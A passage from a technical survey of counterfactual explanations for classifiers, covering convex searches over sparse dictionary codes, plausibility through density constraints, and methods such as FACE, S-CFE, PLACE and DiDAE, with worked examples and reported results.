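$$a^\top \delta \ge t, \qquad a = P^\top w, \qquad t = -\big(w^\top (Pz + b) + w_0\big)$$

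The entry $a_j$ is how much the score rises for each added unit of atom $j$, and $t$ is how far the rebuilt input falls short. The constraint is still a single linear inequality, but it has one unknown per atom instead of one per pixel. As in pixel space, minimizing the L1 norm of $\delta$ gives a linear program, and minimizing the squared L2 norm gives a convex quadratic program.

The same substitution keeps any convex constraint convex because $f$ is affine, which means it multiplies $\delta$ by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Artelt and Hammer justify this step by claiming that the composition of two convex functions is convex, which is false in general. Both $-u$ and $\delta^2$ are convex, but setting $u = \delta^2$ gives $-\delta^2$, which is not. Their conclusion holds because both of their choices of $f$ are affine. If a non-linear decoder replaces the dictionary, convexity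 is no longer guaranteed, even if the classifier is linear.

Adding linear constraints keeps the problem convex. The condition $z + \delta \ge 0$ keeps the amounts non-negative, and limits on every entry of $P(z + \delta) + b$ keep the pixels within the permitted brightness range. However, the constrained problem may have no solution. For example, if every atom lowers the score and the amounts cannot be negative, the highest possible score is that of the base $b$, which may be too low. A convex solver will then report that the problem is infeasible, which means that no edit of these atoms within these constraints can produce the requested prediction.

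### A search worked by hand

This example reuses the input $x = (1.2, 1.6, 0.3, 0.4)$, with the atoms $p_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$ and $p_2 = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8)$, a base of zero and the refitted code $(2, 0.5)$, which rebuilds $x$ exactly. The classifier has weights $w = (-0.6, -0.8, 2.8, 0.4)$ and no constant term. The input scores $-0.72 - 1.28 + 0.84 + 0.16 = -1$, and the user asks for a score of at least 0.

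In pixel space, the shortest change under the Euclidean distance points in the direction of $w$. Since $w$ has length 3, the change is $w/9$, or about $(-0.07, -0.09, 0.31, 0.04)$, with length 0.333. The atoms cannot produce this change because both have their third and fourth entries in the ratio 3 to 4, while the change raises the third entry seven times as much as the fourth. The part of the change outside the atoms' span has length 0.222. Rebuilding this counterfactual from the atoms would remove that part and leave a score of about $-0.44$, so the prediction would revert.

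For the search over codes, the gains per unit are $a_1 = w^\top p_1 = -1$ and $a_2 = w^\top p_2 = 2$, and the condition is $-\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 \ge 1$. Adding 0.5 of $p_2$ satisfies it with an L1 change of 0.5, whereas using $p_1$ alone would require removing a whole unit of it. The smallest L1 change is therefore $\delta = (0, 0.5)$, which gives the code $(2, 1)$ and the counterfactual $(1.2, 1.6, 0.6, 0.8)$. The smallest L2 change is $(-0.2, 0.4)$, which uses both atoms.

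| Search | Counterfactual | Length of the change in pixels | Atoms changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 on pixels | (1.13, 1.51, 0.61, 0.44) | 0.333 | None fits: 0.222 lies outside the span |
| L2 on the code | (1.08, 1.44, 0.54, 0.72) | 0.447 | 2 |
| L1 on the code | (1.2, 1.6, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 1 |

All three counterfactuals score exactly 0. The L1 edit is the longest in pixel space, but it has the shortest description because it only doubles the amount of $p_2$ in the input. No edit of these atoms could reveal that the classifier gives the third entry seven times the weight of the fourth.

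A score of exactly 0 is on the boundary, and in practice the counterfactual should lie a little beyond it. Convex solvers do not accept strict inequalities, so Artelt and Hammer suggest adding a small number to the condition, though they found they could often replace "less than" with "at most". A larger margin is safer for images, because rounding pixel values when saving the file can push a borderline image back across the boundary. In the example, requiring a score of 0.2 raises the edit from 0.5 to 0.6 of $p_2$.

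### L1 or L2 on the change

Artelt and Hammer do not specify the penalty, and the search stays convex with either the L1 or the L2 norm. For a single linear condition with no limits on the amounts, both solutions have simple formulas. The L1 search changes only the atom with the largest $|a_j|$, by the amount $t/a_j$. The L2 search changes all atoms in proportion to their gains, $\delta = t\,a / \lVert a \rVert_2^2$, so every atom that affects the score appears in the explanation. With 50 atoms, the explanation usually contains 50 changes, most of them small.

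The L1 penalty is the better default when a person has to read the result, but the input affects only the amount of the atom, not which atom is chosen. That choice depends on $a$, which comes from the classifier and the dictionary. With a two-class linear classifier, two very different fours would therefore receive the same atom to turn them into nines. A reader who sees only one of these explanations could easily think that the atom was chosen for that particular four.

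Requiring non-negative amounts makes the explanation depend more on the input, because the search cannot remove more of an atom than the input contains. Suppose the user in the worked example asked for a score of at most $-3$ instead. Removing $p_2$ lowers the score most per unit of change, so without the constraint the search would remove a whole unit of it and end with a code of $(2, -0.5)$. With the constraint, it can remove only the 0.5 that the input contains, which lowers the score to $-2$, and it has to add a unit of $p_1$ to reach $-3$.

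The L1 search also depends on the scale of the atoms. Halving the length of an atom halves its gain per unit and may make the search choose another atom, so all atoms should have the same length. Another option is to divide each $|\delta_j|$ by how much the amount of that atom usually varies, as Wachter and colleagues did for the features of a table. They measured variation by the median absolute deviation, which fails for sparse codes. If fewer than half of the training examples use an atom, its median amount and median absolute deviation are both zero, so the search would divide by zero. Using the standard deviation of the amounts avoids this.

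Overlapping atoms cause a different problem. If the dictionary also contained a near copy of $p_2$ with a gain of 1.99, the L1 search would not use it, and a slightly different dictionary or classifier could reverse the choice. The L2 search would use nearly equal amounts of both. Listing the sizes $t/|a_j|$ of the best single-atom edits is therefore worthwhile, and requires only one matrix multiplication. If several edits are almost the same size, the explanation should include all of them.

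Neither penalty measures how much the image visibly changes. Replacing one unit of an atom with one unit of another changes the code by 2 in the L1 norm, but if both atoms have length 1 and their inner product is 0.9, the image changes by only about 0.45 in the L2 norm. Adding a multiple of $\lVert P\delta \rVert_2^2$ to the objective also penalises the visible change and keeps the problem convex.

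### More than two classes

Softmax regression, the usual linear classifier for several classes, computes a score $w_k^\top x + \beta_k$ for each class $k$ and predicts the class with the highest score. The exponentials that turn scores into probabilities do not change their order. As Artelt and Hammer show, requesting class $i$ therefore amounts to one linear inequality for every other class. For codes with non-negative amounts, the full linear program is

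$$\min_{u,\,v} \; \sum_k (u_k + v_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_i - w_j)^\top \big(P(z + u - v) + b\big) + \beta_i - \beta_j \ge \epsilon \;\; \text{for all } j \ne i, \quad u \ge 0, \quad 0 \le v \le z$$

Here $u$ contains the amounts added, $v$ the amounts removed, and $\epsilon$ is the margin. The change is $\delta = u - v$.

The additional inequalities matter because an edit that raises the requested class above the current one may still leave a third class with the highest score. Suppose that the condition from the worked example, $-\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 \ge 1$, only ensures that the requested class beats the current one. Suppose also that the requested class starts 0.4 ahead of a third class, and that this lead grows by 1 for each unit of $p_1$ added and shrinks by 1 for each unit of $p_2$ added. The edit $(0, 0.5)$ would then put the third class ahead by 0.1. The smallest L1 change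 that satisfies both conditions is $(0.2, 0.6)$, which has an L1 norm of 0.8 and changes both atoms.

In general, at least one optimal solution changes, besides any atoms it removes completely, no more atoms than there are classes tied with the requested one (up to the margin). For ten digits, that limit is at most nine atoms. This guarantee is strong for a dictionary of 500 atoms but very weak for one of 10.

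### Other classifiers

Artelt and Hammer's 2019 survey derives constraints for many other models, and the same substitution applies to all of them. For linear, Poisson and exponential regression, two linear inequalities keep the prediction within a chosen tolerance of the requested value. Learning vector quantisation assigns an input the class of its nearest prototype. If all prototypes use the same distance measure, the search solves one convex program for each prototype of the requested class and keeps the solution with the smallest change.

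Quadratic discriminant analysis and Gaussian naive Bayes give quadratic constraints that are generally not convex. With two classes there is only one such constraint, and Artelt and Hammer give an equivalent convex problem for the Euclidean distance. The equivalence relies on having a single constraint, so it is no longer guaranteed when the amounts are also constrained to be non-negative. With more classes, they use approximations.

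For a decision tree, the survey's method checks every leaf with the requested prediction and computes the smallest change that reaches it. This is trivial in pixel space because each threshold on the path concerns one feature, so the search can adjust the features separately. An atom changes many features at once, so a search over codes has to solve a small linear program for each leaf. For ensembles of trees, finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time), and the survey lists only heuristics.

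### What is lost with neural networks

Artelt and Hammer left deep networks to future work. With a deep network, the rebuilding step is still affine, but the set of inputs that receive the requested prediction is no longer convex and may consist of many separate regions. In *S-CFE*, Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2024) count both the classifier's loss and the usual plausibility measures among the non-convex parts of such a search. A dictionary can replace the plausibility measure with linear constraints, but the classifier's loss remains non-convex.

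For a network, a practical search minimises a weighted sum of the prediction loss and the L1 norm of $\delta$. The gradient with respect to $\delta$ is $P^\top$ times the gradient with respect to the pixels, and soft thresholding after each step produces exact zeros. As in pixel space, it helps to start from several points and keep the smallest valid change, but this does not guarantee that no smaller change exists. A search may fail because the atoms cannot produce the requested prediction or because it got stuck, and the failure alone does not show which.

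Exact search is possible for small networks. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives every ReLU unit a binary variable that records whether the unit passes its input on or outputs zero. Fixing all of these variables makes the network linear, so a mixed-integer solver can work through the combinations and skip those that cannot contain a better solution. On networks with two layers of 10 units, this was faster than the gradient-based method DiCE and found closer counterfactuals. DiCE also found no counterfactual for 2 of 500 people in a data set about income. However, the problem is NP-complete, and on larger networks numerical errors in the solver led to missing or more distant counterfactuals.

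*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) explains 3,755 predictions made by networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, trained on 21 tabular data sets. Its exact method looks for a set of features to change, none of which can be left out. The result is not always the nearest counterfactual. The method succeeded every time, in 0.3 seconds on average, and changed about two features. The optimisation method of Wachter and colleagues found a valid counterfactual for 3,357 of the predictions and changed about 20 features on average. The largest network tested had 1,121 parameters, while image classifiers commonly have millions.

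A dictionary should fit easily into either exact method, since rebuilding an input from its code amounts to adding a linear layer in front of the network. For large networks, it is more promising to edit a representation instead of the pixels, as *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* does. If the classifier applied to that representation is linear, the search over codes is convex again, although the decoder that turns the result into an image is not linear.

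### Dropping or keeping the residual

The formula $P(z + \delta) + b$ builds the counterfactual from the atoms alone, so it drops the residual $r = x - Pz - b$. The alternative is to add the edit to the original input:

$$x' = x + P\delta = P(z + \delta) + b + r$$

Both versions are affine and equally easy to solve, but their searches start from different points. The gap $t$ comes from the score of the original input if the counterfactual keeps the residual, and from the score of the rebuilt input if it drops the residual.

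In the worked example the residual is zero, and both versions give the same answer. The input $(1.2, 1.6, 0.06, 0.58)$ has the same refitted code, $(2, 0.5)$, but its residual is $(0, 0, -0.24, 0.18)$, with a squared length about 2% of the input's. The classifier from the example scores this input at $-1.6$ and the rebuilt version at $-1$. Both scores are negative, so the input would pass the check for changed predictions.

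If the search drops the residual, it again adds 0.5 of $p_2$ and reaches a score of 0. The resulting explanation, that the input needs 0.5 more of $p_2$, is wrong because adding that amount to the actual input raises its score only to $-0.6$. The other 0.6 came from dropping the residual, a change that $\delta$ does not include. If the search keeps the residual, it adds 0.8 of $p_2$, which does change the prediction for the actual input.

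Keeping the residual also has drawbacks. The counterfactual no longer lies in the span, so it loses any plausibility the span provided, and the guarantee that Artelt and Hammer prove for averages of plausible atoms no longer applies. If the search turns an image of a four into a zero, the parts of the four's strokes that the atoms could not reconstruct remain as faint marks across the zero. Any adversarial noise in the original image that the atoms did not capture also remains.

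Keeping the residual is better for explaining why a model classified a particular input as it did, because $\delta$ is then the whole change. Dropping it is reasonable if the image has to look clean and the residual hardly affects the score. The user should then see the reconstructed original next to the counterfactual, along with the scores of the original, the reconstruction and the counterfactual. The reconstruction is needed because the counterfactual differs from the original by both the edit and the blur from the encoding.

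The problem disappears if the classifier never receives the residual. CEML's *Plausible counterfactuals*, a code example for handwritten digits from Artelt's Python toolbox, trains the classifier on 40 principal components of each image. Anything outside those components has no influence on the prediction, so removing it is harmless. This option is open only to someone who can train the model, and the explanation then applies to the new model. The example is still a convenient starting point for code, although it uses principal components and a density estimate instead of a sparse dictionary. It also stops with an error if the model already predicts the requested class, which is an easy check to forget.

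### The Digits experiment

Artelt and Hammer offer little evidence for the dictionary method. They tested it with a softmax regression classifier on the Digits data set, which consists of 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits. They used sparse dictionary learning to obtain 10 atoms and encoded all samples with them. For each sample, they then computed the closest counterfactual in pixel space and the one found by searching over codes.

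Their figure shows a four that should become a zero, a three that should become a five, and two zeros that should become a nine and a six. To them, the closest counterfactual mostly looks like an adversarial example, but they can often recognise the target digit in the counterfactual built from atoms. They add that a true evaluation would need an extensive user study, because it is hard to formalise what people find plausible.

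The paper reports no plausibility score for these images, no user study, and no success rate for the search over codes. It also does not state which penalty on $\delta$ was used for the digits, though the experiments with tabular data used the L1 norm. *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), an earlier paper by the same authors, had already named a study with human judges as future work.

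The figure also does not show how much of the improvement comes from the search. A dictionary of only ten atoms excludes most pixel noise whatever the search does, and the method also drops the residual. An image may look more like a digit because of the edit, or simply because everything built from these atoms looks somewhat like a digit. Including the four originals rebuilt from their unchanged codes would have distinguished between these explanations.

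Even if people find such images more plausible, they might not learn more from them. A later user study from the same group, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), compared closest and plausible counterfactuals in an abstract game called Alien Zoo, in which only some plants mattered for the task. Participants who received the closest counterfactuals performed better, though they were no better at stating which plants were relevant. The result may not carry over to images, because the game's features were easy to read and the closest counterfactual was never invisible noise. It is still a reason to test usefulness separately from plausibility.

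## Keeping the counterfactual on the data distribution

A search over codes can return any point in the span of the atoms, and most of those points look nothing like real data. An atom's amount may become negative, as in one of the searches worked by hand, which ended with the code $(2, -0.5)$. This code rebuilds to $(1.2, 1.6, -0.3, -0.4)$, and if the entries are brightness values, the last two are impossible. An amount may also become too large, making a stroke brighter than any real pen mark. Amounts that are normal individually may also form a combination that never occurs. For example, suppose one atom is a stem that leans left and another is a stem that leans right. Every handwritten seven contains one or the other, so a code with a full unit of both gives a cross that no writer would produce.

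Artelt and Hammer make "plausible" precise by setting a minimum density. They call a counterfactual $\delta$-plausible if it solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \theta(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = y' \;\text{ and }\; p(x'; y') \ge \tau$$

where $p(x'; y')$ is the density of the requested class at $x'$ and $\tau$ is the minimum. (Their own symbol for the minimum is $\delta$, hence the name, but $\delta$ already stands for the change to the code.)

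Unlike a probability, a density depends on the units of the data. Doubling all the pixel values in a dataset of 784-pixel images would divide every density by $2^{784}$. The minimum density should therefore be chosen by comparison with the densities of real examples. Artelt and Hammer introduced the definition in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, and in their experiments they set the minimum to the median density of the training examples in the requested class, so half of those examples would fall below it. A lower minimum, such as the density that 95% of real examples exceed, is probably enough to exclude implausible points, and it pulls the counterfactual less strongly towards the centre of the class.

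### The 2021 lemma and its assumption

The dictionary method does not estimate density. Its guarantee comes from a lemma about the convex hull of the atoms, which is the set of all their weighted averages (shifted by the base $b$), with non-negative weights that sum to one. If every point in the hull is $\delta$-plausible, then so is any counterfactual whose code consists of such weights, because it lies in the hull. The hard part is showing that every point in the hull is $\delta$-plausible, and Artelt and Hammer do not check this for their digits.

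The assumption fails for many ordinary dictionaries because each atom belongs to the hull. A code with a 1 for one atom and zeros elsewhere reconstructs that atom plus the base, so this image must also be plausible. If the atom is a single stroke, the image is not a plausible digit. The lemma can therefore apply only to dictionaries of whole prototypes.

The density in the definition is also the density of the requested class. If a search turns a four into a nine and the rebuilt four lies in the hull, the assumption requires the four to be plausible as a nine. When the classes are well separated, this holds only if the minimum density is too low to be useful.

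Even if the atoms are all good examples of one class, the assumption can fail when the dense region is not convex. For an example not in the paper, take data with a single feature, distributed as an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1 and means $-3$ and $3$, and place one atom at each mean. The density is about 0.199 at each atom and about 0.0044 halfway between them, which is about 2% ($2e^{-9/2}$) as high. The code $(0.5, 0.5)$ satisfies the constraints and gives this midpoint. The lemma still holds with a minimum density of 0.0044, but every point between about $-5.8$ and $5.8$ meets this minimum, including the whole gap between the atoms. Only about 0.3% of real data would fall below it.

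Images have the same problem. Adding half a unit of the left-leaning stem to half a unit of the right-leaning one produces two faint crossing strokes, although each atom is a good stem on its own. Sadiku and colleagues had a similar problem when they pulled counterfactuals towards a weighted average of nearby examples from the requested class. With more neighbours, the average included examples from separate clusters and could fall in the empty space between them, so they used only three to five neighbours.

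The assumption holds if the dense region of the class is convex and contains every atom, as it would for a class with a single Gaussian distribution. To test a dictionary, a user can draw random weights, compute the weighted averages of the atoms and estimate their densities. A single low density refutes the assumption, but high densities in a sample don't prove it. The sample should include averages of many atoms as well as pairs, because examples can form a ring that is dense all the way round but empty in the middle.

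The constraints printed with the lemma also need a correction. They require the entries of $z + \delta$ to sum to one and every entry of $\delta$ to be non-negative. If the original code already sums to one, the entries of $\delta$ must sum to zero, and non-negative numbers that sum to zero are all zero. The search could then change nothing. If the code sums to less than one, the search can add atoms but never remove any, and if it sums to more than one, the problem has no solution. The condition that the proof needs is weaker:

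$$\sum_j (z + \delta)_j = 1, \qquad z + \delta \ge 0$$

This allows the code $(0.7, 0.3)$ to become $(0.4, 0.6)$, which the printed version forbids. The printed lemma is true but too restrictive to use.

For a two-class linear classifier, running the classifier once on each atom (plus the base) shows whether the hull contains a valid counterfactual. A linear score over a convex hull is highest at one of the corners, so if any point in the hull receives the requested prediction, at least one corner does too. With more than two classes, an average can receive a prediction that no single atom receives, so this check can confirm that a counterfactual exists but can't rule one out.

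### Safeguards for a search over codes

The simplest safeguard is to keep the changed code non-negative. This adds only linear constraints, but it puts no upper limit on any atom's coefficient.

Requiring the code to sum to one provides that limit. It also means that adding 0.3 of one atom requires removing a total of 0.3 from others, so every edit involves at least two atoms. A reader may mistake this effect of the constraint for a fact about the classifier. The constraint makes sense for a dictionary of whole prototypes, where the explanation reads as "less like this example and more like that one". In a dictionary of strokes, however, a complicated digit needs a larger total than a simple one, so a fixed total would distort both.

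The next step is to learn one dictionary per class, so that the hull consists only of averages of nines, for example. As a replacement for the shared dictionary this would work badly, because the original four still has to be encoded. A better use is to learn both and require the counterfactual to lie close to the hull of the requested class:

$$\big\lVert P(z + \delta) + b - P_{y'} c - b_{y'} \big\rVert_2 \le \rho, \qquad c \ge 0, \quad \sum_j c_j = 1$$

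Here $P_{y'}$ and $b_{y'}$ are the dictionary and base of the requested class, $c$ is a second code that the solver finds together with $\delta$, and $\rho$ is a tolerance, for which the typical residual of held-out nines is a reasonable value. The constraint is convex, and the explanation still uses the shared atoms. If the class has several distinct styles, as in the two-Gaussian example, a separate dictionary for each style avoids averaging across the gap between them. The search then runs once per style and keeps the smallest change.

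Limits taken from observed codes are useful with any dictionary. The user encodes the training examples of the requested class, notes the range of each atom's amount (perhaps between the 1st and 99th percentiles), and keeps the changed code within those ranges. Sadiku and colleagues similarly limit input features to ranges taken from the data or set by the user. Leaving the normal range is also a danger in other methods. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), warn that a search in a generative network's latent space can end outside the distribution the network was trained to decode.

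These limits can make an explanation misleading. If the original code contains an atom that never appears in the requested class, the upper limit for that atom is zero, and the search has to remove it even if it has no effect on the classifier's output. The explanation then includes the removal as though it had affected the classification. Setting each upper limit to the larger of the observed limit and the original amount avoids this. Limits on single atoms also don't prevent odd combinations of atoms, such as the two crossing stems.

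For that reason, the last safeguard is to check the density of the finished counterfactual with an estimate that did not guide the search. In the 2020 experiments, Artelt and Hammer constrained the search with one density model and scored the results with another, a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian on each training example and adds them up. Sadiku and colleagues use the local outlier factor, which divides the average local density of a point's nearest neighbours by the local density of the point itself. Local density is roughly the inverse of a point's average distance to its nearest neighbours. A factor near 1 is normal, and by convention a factor above 1.5 marks an outlier.

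The neighbours should come only from the requested class. Sadiku and colleagues' definition allows neighbours from any class, so an adversarial image that differs from a real four by invisible noise would get almost the same score as the four itself, because it lies right beside it. Both checks also work better on short vectors than on raw pixels, so *FCx* computes the local outlier factor in the latent space of a neural network. The code is a similarly short description of the image.

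### Constraining the density directly

When a good density model of the requested class is available, it can be part of the search. The 2020 method models the class as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of $m$ Gaussians. The dense region of a mixture is generally not convex, so Artelt and Hammer replace the sum with its largest term. The sum is never smaller than its largest term and at most $m$ times as large, so any point that passes the simplified test also passes the original one. For a component with weight $\pi_j$, mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$ in $d$ dimensions, taking logarithms gives

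$$(x' - \mu_j)^\top \Sigma_j^{-1} (x' - \mu_j) \le -2\log\tau + 2\log\pi_j - d\log(2\pi) - \log\det\Sigma_j$$

The allowed region for each component is an ellipsoid around its mean, which is convex. The method solves one problem per component and keeps the closest counterfactual. In the two-Gaussian example with a minimum density of 0.1, the ellipsoids are the intervals from $-4.2$ to $-1.8$ and from 1.8 to 4.2, so the search can't end in the gap between them.

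The constraint stays convex when $P(z + \delta) + b$ replaces $x'$, so the user can add it to the search over codes. The user can also fit the mixture to the codes, which have fewer dimensions, but a Gaussian fits them poorly because most of their entries are exactly zero.

Artelt and Hammer tested the method on five data sets, with random requested classes and the Manhattan distance. For softmax regression, the median results were:

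| Data set | Log density, nearest | Log density, constrained | Distance, nearest | Distance, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | −34.55 | −0.75 | 1.80 | 4.06 |
| Digits | −164.03 | −112.40 | 36.74 | 110.10 |
| Wine | −82.31 | −37.58 | 5.19 | 49.59 |
| Breast cancer | −46.52 | −27.0 | 33.26 | 81.47 |
| House prices | −39.51 | −38.12 | 5.0 | 9.54 |

The constraint raised the density on every data set, though hardly at all for house prices. The search took about 70 milliseconds per sample, compared with 30 without the constraint. The counterfactuals were also much further from the original samples, three times as far for digits and almost ten times as far for wine. Setting the minimum density at the median probably explains part of this increase. The results don't include the densities of real test examples, so it is unclear whether −112 is typical of a real digit.

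By eye, most of the constrained digits looked like the requested class. Artelt and Hammer also noticed that softmax regression and a decision tree led to almost the same images, with median distances of 110 and 115. They prove that removing the classifier from the optimization does not change the counterfactual if the classifier already gives the requested label to the nearest sufficiently dense point of that class. The counterfactual then describes the data and would be the same for any classifier that labels this point correctly, which is a reason to test its fidelity separately.

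This method is the best choice for linear classifiers and trees when there are enough examples to estimate the covariances. Its guarantee is the strongest of the methods compared here, but it holds only for the fitted mixture. Artelt and Hammer first reduced the digit images to 40 principal components and left high-dimensional data to future work.

### Paths through real examples

Another way to guarantee plausibility is to return a real example. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, build a graph whose nodes are the training examples and connect those that lie close together. The weight of an edge between $x_i$ and $x_j$ is

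$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat p\Big(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\Big) \cdot \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

so a step costs more if it is long or if its midpoint lies in a sparse region. The user sets a minimum density and a minimum confidence for the requested prediction, and can delete edges that stand for impossible changes, such as becoming younger. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the cheapest route from the input to an example that meets the requirements.

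The logarithm makes the penalty for sparse regions mild. In the two-Gaussian example, a short step at the centre of the gap has only about 3.4 times the weight of a step of the same length at one of the means, although the density is 45 times lower. Keeping paths out of sparse regions therefore depends much on the limit on edge length. In one test on artificial data, Poyiadzi and colleagues found no counterfactual with a limit of 0.25 and two neighbours per example, a good one with 0.35 and four neighbours, and a bad one with 0.80 and ten. They recommend starting with strict settings and relaxing them until a path appears. The shortest-path algorithm also needs non-negative weights, but a density can exceed 1, which makes the logarithm positive and the weight negative. The density estimate therefore has to be rescaled so that it never exceeds 1.

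To turn each of two handwritten zeros into an eight, the method passed through a series of other zeros before reaching an eight. Such a path helps a loan applicant who has to change their situation in realistic steps. It explains an image classifier less well, because someone else wrote the final eight, so it differs from the original in slant, thickness and position as well as in the part that changes the class.

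The size of the data set also limits FACE. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that a common implementation needs memory that grows with the square of the number of examples, so it uses only a sample of the data. Shao and Kersting (2022), in *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models*, searched only the first 1,000 training examples to keep the computation time reasonable. FACE then reached the requested class for 54% of their MNIST digits and 50% of the people in an income data set, while the method of Wachter and colleagues always succeeded. The small sample may partly explain FACE's lower success rate. Shao and Kersting add that the training data may be private, and FACE gives the user someone's actual record as the explanation.

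### Density penalties for neural networks

With a neural network, the search is no longer convex, and plausibility usually becomes one term in a weighted sum. S-CFE, the method of Sadiku and colleagues, minimises the squared distance, the classifier's loss and the negative of a density estimate. The estimate can be a kernel density estimate, a Gaussian mixture or the average of neighbours described above. After each gradient step, it keeps the $m$ most useful feature changes and resets the rest to their original values. A user can therefore set the number of changes exactly, which an L1 penalty doesn't allow.

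Sadiku and colleagues tested S-CFE on 1,000 MNIST digits with a convolutional network and allowed changes to 25 of the 784 pixels. With the mixture, 99.1% of the counterfactuals were valid and the average local outlier factor was 1.21. With the average of neighbours, the figures were 99.8% and 1.30. An earlier density-based method reached 99.3% and 1.32 but changed 118 pixels. S-CFE took 55 seconds per 100 images with the mixture and 13 with the neighbours. The outlier factors call for caution because the neighbours could come from any class and an image with only 25 changed pixels is still close to the original.

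They also compared S-CFE with the 2020 method of Artelt and Hammer on linear classifiers, using 100 test points for each data set:

| Data set and method | Local outlier factor | Euclidean distance | Features changed | Seconds per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, S-CFE with mixture | 1.20 | 2.62 | 1.00 | 12.1 |
| Housing, 2020 method | 1.31 | 1.61 | 1.13 | 26.7 |
| Wine, S-CFE with mixture | 0.98 | 2.09 | 1.00 | 11.4 |
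| Wine, 2020 method | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.37 | 22.3 |

All the counterfactuals were valid. S-CFE was faster, but the 2020 method found much closer counterfactuals, and the differences in the outlier factor are small compared with its spread (the standard deviations for housing are 0.27 and 0.57). The sparsity is less impressive than it looks, because the "features" here are eight principal components, and changing one component can change every original feature. For a linear classifier, these results give little reason to give up the convex method's guarantee. S-CFE is preferable for differentiable classifiers that the convex method cannot handle, and it could limit the number of changed atoms if it ran on codes instead of pixels.

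For larger images, Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, estimate the density of a representation. Their method, PLACE, encodes the image as a vector $v$, searches for a changed vector $v'$, and decodes it into the counterfactual $x'$. A normalizing flow supplies the density. This is an invertible neural network that turns the vector into one with a simple known distribution, so the density it assigns to any vector can be computed exactly. The search minimises

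$$\lambda_1 \max\big(0.5 + \epsilon - p(y' \mid x'),\, 0\big) + \lambda_2 \lVert v' - v \rVert_2 - \lambda_3 \log p_F(v' \mid y') + \lambda_4\, \text{LPIPS}(x, x')$$

where $p(y' \mid x')$ is the classifier's probability for the requested class and $p_F$ the density from the flow. LPIPS measures how different two images are in the features of another neural network. The first term disappears once the probability exceeds one half by the margin $\epsilon$, so the search has no reason to push the prediction further.

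Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared PLACE with two other methods that search in a latent space, CLARITY and REVISE. The task was to change whether a classifier predicted a smile in face photographs from the CelebA data set. All three methods always produced valid counterfactuals. FID compares the statistics of the generated images with those of real ones. Lower values of FID, LPIPS and distance are better.

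| Method | LPIPS | FID | Distance | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLACE | 0.21 | 124 | 92.7 | −1951 |
| CLARITY | 0.244 | 105 | 79.0 | −2210 |
| REVISE | 0.952 | 443 | 265.4 | −1909 |

REVISE has the highest density and by far the worst FID, so the flow's density is a poor measure of realism here. On MNIST, PLACE has the highest log density, −120.7 against −134.1 for CLARITY and −135.7 for REVISE, at a slightly greater distance. But Lenkiewicz and colleagues score the results with the same flow that PLACE optimises, so a high score is mainly evidence that the optimisation worked. They report no human judgements of realism and leave comparison with diffusion models, the main alternative for images, to future work.

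Shao and Kersting's comparison suggests the same caution. Their method follows the gradient of a density model, and its MNIST counterfactuals had an average log density of −725 under that model. The images from FACE, which were real training digits, averaged −734. They also point out that normalizing flows consistently fail certain tests of recognising images from outside the training distribution. A density far above that of real examples is therefore also a warning sign, and the separate check should test whether the counterfactual's density falls within the range of held-out examples of the requested class.

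PLACE is worth considering when the images are too complex for a dictionary of pixels and a suitable encoder and decoder already exist. However, its change to the representation is not sparse and has no accompanying list of atoms, so a user who needs to name what changed would have to compare the two images by eye or learn a dictionary for the representation.

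## Explaining deep image classifiers by editing representations

Atoms made of pixels work for small, centred digits but fail on photographs. Hair covers different pixels in every portrait, so an atom that shows one person's blond hair would leave a blond patch on the next person's forehead. A weighted sum of a few images cannot darken hair without otherwise changing it for every pose, haircut and lighting condition.

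A large image encoder can do the part of this work that a weighted sum can't. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, summarises a 128-by-128 colour image (49,152 values) in 768 numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a property such as blond hair corresponds to roughly one direction in this 768-dimensional space, wherever the hair is in the image. If so, a dictionary learned from these representations can contain an atom for hair colour.

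But editing that atom produces another 768 numbers, which people can't view as a picture and an image classifier can't take as input. No formula converts them back into an image, because the encoder discards much of the pose, layout and texture, so many different images have nearly the same representation. A decoder has to supply the missing details, preferably from the original photograph.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) combines these parts in a method called DiDAE (disentangled diffusion autoencoder). Unlike PLACE, which changes the whole representation at once, DiDAE changes one atom, or sometimes two, so every counterfactual comes with a record of the edit.

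### From the image to an edited representation

DiDAE first runs the image $x$ through a frozen encoder $\Phi$, one whose weights no later training changes. The result is the representation $v = \Phi(x)$. The dictionary then gives a code $z$ with $v \approx Pz + b$, just as it did for pixels. To edit atom $k$, DiDAE replaces its coefficient $z_k$ with a new value $z_k'$:

$$v' = v + (z_k' - z_k)\, p_k$$

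The edit starts from the original representation and not from the rebuilt one, so it keeps the residual.

DiDAE next decides whether to raise or lower the coefficient. It fits a linear approximation of the classifier, $s(v) = w^\top v + w_0$, by least-squares regression on the training images. The regression target is the classifier's output for one class minus its output for the other. The fit takes seconds and is done once per classifier. Adding a unit of atom $k$ changes the score by $w^\top p_k$, so the sign of that product determines the direction of the edit. If the classifier is itself a linear layer on top of the same encoder, it needs no approximation. If it is a separate network that takes pixels as input, the approximation may be poor, but it is used here only to choose the direction.

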